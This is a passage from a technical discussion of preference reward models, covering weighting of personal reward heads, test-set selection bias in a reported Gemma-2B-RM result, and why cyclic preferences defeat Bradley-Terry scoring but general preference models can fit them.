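Here $L_i$ is the average loss of head $i$ on the person's own comparisons. The rule scores each head separately. A head that detects only "both correct" predicts at chance when neither response is fully correct, so it has a higher loss than a head for overall quality, even if it supplies exactly what the other heads lack. The weights also differ little. A head with a loss of 0.40 gets only 1.3 times the weight of a head that always predicts at chance, whose loss is 0.69.

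Luo and colleagues report that the best of their 100 heads on Gemma-2B-RM predicted preferences about humour with 96.4% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for a single trained head. They picked the best head using the test data, which had little more than 80 comparisons per category. If all 100 heads had guessed at random, independently of each other, the best would still have scored about 64%. The humour result is far above that, so some heads specialise, but picking the best head on the test data overstates its margin over the single head. On RewardBench as a whole, the best head scored 73.5% and the single head 73.3%.

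Optimising against a personal head is especially worrying because a few comparisons determine all its weights. A policy trained on one person's score will drift towards bundles that person never judged, where the score relies entirely on what the shared features learned from other people's data.

### Cyclic preferences

Sun and colleagues cite a 2023 objection from Munos and colleagues that the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent preferences that go in a circle. This limit is easy to confuse with additivity, but an MLP head or a retrained backbone doesn't remove it, because each still gives every response one score, and scores always form a ranking.

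General preference models drop the single score and predict the choice from both responses together. In one form, each response $i$ gets two numbers, $p_i$ and $q_i$, and the log-odds of preferring response 1 to response 2 are

$$p_1q_2 - q_1p_2$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, as it should. If every $q$ is 1, the formula reduces to $p_1 - p_2$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. The formula can also fit the earlier circle of preferences among A, B and the bundle. If we treat each pair of numbers as an arrow, three arrows of length 0.89 at angles of 0°, 120° and 240° give log-odds of 0.69 for each of the three preferences.

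This flexibility does not produce complementarity. Suppose $p$ and $q$ are linear functions of a frozen embedding for which $\delta$ is zero. Under the formula for the four cells, B can add some amount $\kappa$ more next to A than it adds alone, but A then adds $\kappa$ less next to B than it adds alone. With a real interaction, the two differences would be equal. Here the outcomes look like complements by one calculation and substitutes by the other, and the two differences average to zero.

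Optimising a policy is also harder without a single score to maximise. One can train the policy to win as often as possible against some opponent, but the best response depends on the opponent when preferences form a circle, with A beating B, the bundle beating A, and B beating the bundle. A policy could therefore learn to produce the bundle if trained against A and to avoid it if trained against B, even if nobody's opinion of the two outcomes had changed.
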